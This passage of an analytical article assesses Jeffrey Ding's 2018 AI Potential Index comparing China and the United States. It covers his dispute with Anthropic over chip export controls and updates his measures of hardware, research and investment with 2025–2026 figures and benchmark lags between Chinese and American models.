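| Firms' use of cloud computing (2018) | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–2021) | 29 | 159 |

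The last row was Ding's measure of how many universities could teach AI to a basic standard. In an interview that June, he recalled about 100 in China and about 400 in the United States, a ratio of four to one. The written testimony is the better source, and it puts China further behind, at more than five to one. Because the measure counts institutions, it gives the same weight to a university with one published researcher as to one with a hundred, and it doesn't show how many engineers each trains.

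Some technologies, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, had spread very quickly in China. Ding explained that payment apps had few established credit card systems to displace there and required no special skills from consumers. He expected AI to spread more like industrial robots and business software, which require trained staff and earlier investment. This was his real disagreement with Allison and Schmidt. He grouped them with analysts preoccupied by innovation, which isn't quite fair, because they had argued that China would win on implementation. But they relied heavily on consumer apps, data and numbers of graduates, all of which Ding considered poor guides to how factories and offices would use AI.

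His evidence from cloud computing and robots is indirect, and by 2023 some of it was five or six years old. Surveys of AI adoption are harder to reconcile with his argument. The one behind the 2019 index by Castro and colleagues put China ahead in the share of firms using AI. Ding's distinction between casual experiments and serious use might explain this, since a firm can report using AI after a small trial. He cited an April 2024 Reuters Institute survey in which only 7 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Japanese said they used ChatGPT every day. That survey covered six countries but not China, so it supports his point that adoption was slow in general but doesn't show that it was slower in China. For China, Ding relied on a Chinese media report that many companies did "not really use large models", which is useful but gives no rate to compare with America's.

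Ding told both the commission and the Senate that his argument applied mainly to economic growth, and that measures of innovation might rightly take priority when the concern is military power or control of supply chains. People who talk about an AI race are often worried about those. Press coverage didn't always mention this limit, but it did convey the main idea. Robert Delaney, for example, reported in the South China Morning Post that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI.

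### The dispute with Anthropic

On May 14, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published a paper describing two scenarios for competition with China in 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is about even. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company argued that access to advanced chips was the critical bottleneck and that democracies had to defend their lead in computing power, or authoritarian governments might set the rules for AI. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026) reported that the company also warned about mass surveillance and the difficulty of monitoring AI safety if China caught up. Anthropic wanted stronger efforts to keep restricted chips out of Chinese laboratories.

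Anthropic also thought a government that controlled a newly capable model could put it to military use "in weeks, not years". If that is right, even a short lead could matter a great deal, and slow adoption across the wider economy would be little reassurance.

Ding (2026) replied twelve days later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's confidence to religious dogma and disputed seven of its assumptions. Ding noted that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that the date now seemed to be 2028. His own research found that general-purpose technologies had taken decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also repeated that Chinese businesses used cloud computing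 at half the American rate, and argued that China's efforts to share technology between civilian firms and the military lagged well behind America's.

Ding also rejected the idea that American and Chinese AI were two separate national systems, much as he had in 2018. The American start-up Perplexity, for instance, was offering its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He doubted that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, especially if tighter chip controls made it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety.

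The complaint about slipping dates doesn't prove much, because the period Amodei had originally named was still under way when Ding wrote. The history of electricity is stronger evidence, but electrification required new wiring and machinery, while software can be copied at once. (Lee had made this argument in 2018, in a part of his book that Ding and his co-authors admired.) Ding's example of how organizations have to adjust can also be used against his argument. Three engineers at OpenAI had built a product without writing any of its code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI. That was a real burden, but a small one for such a large change in how they worked.

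Ding acknowledged that AI might differ from earlier technologies, particularly if AI systems begin to speed up their own development. He also saw "some validity" in Anthropic's concern that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws could give the government early access to a model that was good at finding them. Such a model could be dangerous without spreading through the economy, and his diffusion argument covers that kind of case least well. A reader who said Ding's book had shaped their views commented under the post that Ding was wrong to give rapid self-improvement so little attention.

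Much of the disagreement therefore depends on timing. Ding thinks chip controls encourage China to build an independent chip industry and to arrange its supply chains so that future controls won't work. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China will have time to do both, and the controls may do the United States more harm than good. If the decisive effects come within two or three years, as Anthropic expects, a temporary lead in computing power could outweigh that harm.

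## How the estimate compares with the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Most of the AIPI's figures date from 2015 to 2017, before large language models became the centre of the field. Some of what Ding counted matters less now, so an update has to change the measures as well as the numbers. The table compares one of his proxies for each driver with the nearest current figure. Every percentage is a share of the world total.

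| Driver | Ding's proxy | China | United States | Nearest current measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% | AI supercomputer capacity, July 2025 | 14% | 74% |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% | No good equivalent | – | – |
| Research | AAAI presentations, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% | Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
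| Commercial | Investment, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% | Private investment, 2025 | 3.6% | 82.9% |

### Hardware and export controls

Ding's semiconductor figures covered chips of every kind, but AI now depends on a narrow class of specialised processors, so each country's share of those is a better measure. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, put the US share of AI supercomputer capacity at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. That puts China at 19 percent of the US level, compared with 13 percent for hardware in Ding's index. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Haag called the Chinese figures unreliable, partly because they may miss smuggled chips.

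Broader counts differ widely. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of twelve to one. Haag gave 33.4 million installed servers for the United States and 21.2 million for China, a ratio of 1.6 to one. Neither count separates AI chips from ordinary ones. China has about two and a half times America's capacity to generate electricity, an input that Ding left out and that data centres now need in huge amounts.

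Export controls add another difficulty, because Chinese labs use chips that aren't in China. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote that they heard at an AI conference in Shanghai that July that Chinese developers still trained their best models largely on hardware of the same class as Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they reached through partners abroad. The developers considered Huawei's chips about two generations behind, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system. Graylin thought this was an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less effective at making them cheap to run. According to ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, several smaller Chinese chip-makers want to compete with the Nvidia 4090, a chip for running models,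 rather than with the chips that train the most advanced ones.

A US rule targeting the offshore route took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to offshore computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

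Graylin had concluded in the summer that the controls had hampered Chinese labs, but that further tightening would achieve less and less because the labs had learned to work around them. The new rule is a hard test of that view because renting chips abroad was one of the main workarounds. The rule is too recent for its effect to be visible in any model's performance.

### Data

Counting mobile users made some sense when the obvious uses of AI were recommending products and recognising faces, because an app with more users collected more examples of what it had to predict. Language models learn mostly from web text, which developers in either country can gather. The largest training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, and the number of phone users in a country has little effect on them.

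The quality of training data matters more than it did in 2018. Stanford HAI cites projections that developers could run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. AI-written text helps in later stages of training but hasn't replaced human text in the main stage. Careful data selection also helps. On several tests, Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, came close to Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times its size. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* judged that the United States probably still had the advantage in high-quality training data.

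Users may become important again for a different reason. Nathan Lambert suggested in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that labs with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. But those users can live anywhere, which favours companies with worldwide products. Sheehan made the same argument about data in general in 2019.

China's clearest data advantage is in medicine. One firm told Graylin that it had free access to data on about 300 million patients a year, and he knew of no comparable arrangement in the United States or the European Union. Such access could improve medical AI without helping language models much. A single national score for data would hide this difference, and no current figure can simply replace Ding's 20 to 5.5.

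### Research

China now produces far more AI research than the United States. In 2024 it accounted for 17.8 percent of AI papers and 20.6 percent of citations, compared with 7.3 and 12.6 percent for the United States, according to Stanford data cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). The data cover only English-language publications, so they probably understate China's output.

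Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of papers shows how its average paper compares with the world's. By this measure, Chinese papers received about 16 percent more citations than average and American papers 73 percent more. For 2016, Castro and colleagues had put Chinese papers 6 percent below average and American papers 83 percent above. The methods differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but China's research seems to have improved in quality as well as quantity, while still receiving fewer citations per paper than American research.

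The 100 most-cited AI papers each year show a similar shift. The American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the Chinese count rose from 33 to 41, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). Chinese methods have also spread abroad. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that uses less computing power. Developers elsewhere have since used it widely to train models that reason step by step.

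Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. CIW reported that China overtook the United States in conference papers on responsible AI in 2025, by 812 to 394. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322. American research on the subject is unlikely to have halved in a year, so a change in the conferences or in how papers were counted may explain part of the reversal.

On talent, Stanford HAI found that the United States still had more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but that the number moving there had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Most of that fall was recent, and it would take years to reduce a lead that immigration built over decades.

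### Investment

China has fallen furthest behind in investment. In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. The United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies, and China had 161. China's 48 percent share of start-up funding in 2017 now looks like an exception. A few very large deals, including $40 billion for OpenAI, inflated the American total for 2025.

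These figures leave out government funding. Stanford HAI cited an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if China had spent all of that in 2025, its total for the year would have been $196 billion, still well below America's. The guidance funds make more difference over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025, private investment came to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, or 17 percent of the American total. Adding the guidance funds, and the $20 billion that the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, raises China's total to about 41 percent of America's. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match and Haag warned that local corruption and poor choices may have wasted some of the Chinese money.

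The private figures are uncertain too. Stanford's data imply that Chinese companies had raised 25 percent as much as American ones by the end of 2024. Haag also gave venture capital figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those figures total $276 billion for China and $598 billion for the United States since 2012, which puts China at 46 percent of the American total.

The number of AI companies is also hard to establish. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) counted 9,500 in the United States, nearly five times as many as in China, whereas in Ding's figures the United States had less than twice as many. ITIF used Crunchbase data and warned that studies define an AI company differently.

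### Why the index has no exact update

An exact update would need current shares of semiconductor production, FPGA financing, mobile users, AAAI presentations and AI experts, all counted as Ding's sources counted them. It would still have the problem with mobile users. A rough calculation with the other three drivers can show whether China has gained, but it should not be treated as a new edition of the AIPI.

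The calculation below, which is not Ding's, uses supercomputer capacity for hardware, the average of private investment and newly funded companies for the commercial sector, and either citations or the 100 most-cited papers for research.

| Drivers included | China as a share of the US score, Ding's figures | Current figures, using citations | Current figures, using top papers |
|---|---|---|---|
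| Hardware, research and commercial sector | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Hardware and research only | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

China has lost ground if investment is counted, but has gained ground otherwise. State funding makes investment the hardest driver to measure.

### Other composite indexes

Several organisations have published composite indexes since 2023, and they disagree more than Ding's critics and defenders ever did about his.

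| Index | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI (2018) | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, as reported in October 2025 | 40.17 | 70.06 | 0.57 |
| The same tool, as reported in December 2025 | 36.95 | 78.6 | 0.47 |
| International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index (2023) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index (2024) | 72.01 | 87.03 | 0.83 |
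| Li and Yin (2025) | 59.4 | 68.1 | 0.87 |

Stanford's tool is the closest to the AIPI in approach. It combines 42 indicators, such as papers, patents and private investment, and lets users change the weights (Stanford HAI, *Global AI Power Rankings*, 2024). The October scores come from Haag and the December ones from LatestLY. A country's ratio can evidently change by 0.1 between versions published only months apart.

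The International Monetary Fund and Oxford Insights measure how ready a country is to use AI, which depends heavily on its institutions, skills and infrastructure. China ranks 30th and 23rd on their indexes, behind much smaller countries with little AI industry. Yet its score is a larger share of the US score on these indexes than on Stanford's, where it ranks second, because nearly every country gets a substantial score for readiness. India ranks 71st on the Monetary Fund's index with 64 percent of the US score. Half the score means half as much only on a scale where zero means none, as with Ding's shares of a world total.

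In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) scored each indicator between fixed lower and upper limits ("anchors") and combined seven dimensions, with research and industry weighted at 20 percent each. This method can shrink very large differences. Li and Yin noted that American private investment in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's, but the United States received only 14.8 of the 20 points for industry and China 11.2. They also included "social impact", where China led by 7.0 points to 4.1 because of strengths such as mobile payments and industrial robots. Without that dimension, the ratio of China's score to the American score falls only from 0.87 to 0.82, so the scoring method probably affects the result more than the choice of dimensions.

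Their regional and national scores may also not be on the same scale. East China received 71.7 out of 100 for technical performance, while China as a whole received 9.98 out of 15, or 67 percent, even though a country's best models can't be worse than those of one of its regions.

### How far behind Chinese models are

American and Chinese AI systems can now be compared directly, which Ding made little attempt to do in 2018. On the website Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, according to CIW.

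The usual way to report this gap is as 2.7 percent, but Arena's scale has no natural zero, so the percentage means very little. The difference of 39 points is more informative. Under the standard formula for ratings of this kind, the higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Voters would prefer the American model about 56 times out of 100. That is a small advantage, but a vote on a single answer may not show which model is better at long or difficult work.

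The gap can also be measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, when it was 52 days behind by the same method.

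Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Some Chinese models are closed, and American companies may have stronger unreleased models.

Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its October report, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private tests are probably a better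 guide to performance on new problems. Three months is a fair figure for the best Chinese model on broad public benchmarks, but not for every task.

### How a large gap in inputs can go with a short lag

Rapid growth in computing power partly explains why these lags are so short despite America's fivefold lead in supercomputer capacity. If the leader has k times as much compute as a follower, and both grow g-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log(k) / log(g) years. Haag's figures give k = 74/14, or 5.3, and Stanford HAI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using that rate for g gives a lag of 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

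Better algorithms shorten the lag further, because developers can get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, effective compute would grow almost tenfold a year and the lag would fall to about nine months. That is close to the result on private benchmarks, but still about three times Raschka's figure.

The rest probably comes from the advantages of following a leader. A lab that knows an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments the leader ran, and it can learn from published papers and the leader's products. National chip totals also exaggerate the difference between individual labs, since most of America's chips are used to serve customers or belong to companies other than the one with the best model. And Chinese labs have rented some of the chips they lack at home.

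Even so, according to 4o4-ai, Lambert found it "surprising" that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given their advantage in compute. He added that closed models tended to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. A chip shortage may also affect things that benchmarks don't test, such as how many people a company can serve and at what cost.

The AIPI was therefore a poor guide to how good Chinese models would become. Ding had called it a measure of potential, and in 2018 it was reasonable to expect that a country with half the inputs of the United States would produce clearly weaker systems. But the best Chinese language models have trailed the best American ones by only months.

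### Ding's 2023 account of language models

Ding discussed this lag in his June 2023 interview. Drawing on a report he had co-written, he said that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Nothing since has shown that he was wrong about that period, but the lag has now shrunk to a fraction of that length, even on the private benchmarks.

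Ding's reason for the delay suggested that it would last. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment, whereas the best Chinese labs had to meet commercial targets and so would invest in an approach only after others had proved it. DeepSeek doesn't fit this description. Graylin and colleagues reported that it had no conventional business model and depended on its standing as a national champion. Ding's reasoning still helps explain why Chinese labs have mostly followed, but he underestimated how closely they could follow.

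He also doubted Chinese labs' training methods. Among 26 language models from 2020 to 2022, he had found none like InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback to give better and less toxic answers. He acknowledged that he might have missed one, and suspected that the technique required practical knowledge that papers didn't convey. If it did, Chinese labs had acquired that knowledge by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the closed models.

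Ding was most wrong about open source. He said that open-source techniques, which spread the work of finding uses and faults across many developers, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". Even then, this was hard to reconcile with another of his answers, that the vast majority of Chinese researchers used the American open-source tools PyTorch and TensorFlow. He may have meant something narrower, such as access to the strongest models. Either way, the situation has since reversed. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the country as "heavily embedded in global open-source communities", and by December 2026 the best model that anyone could download was Chinese.
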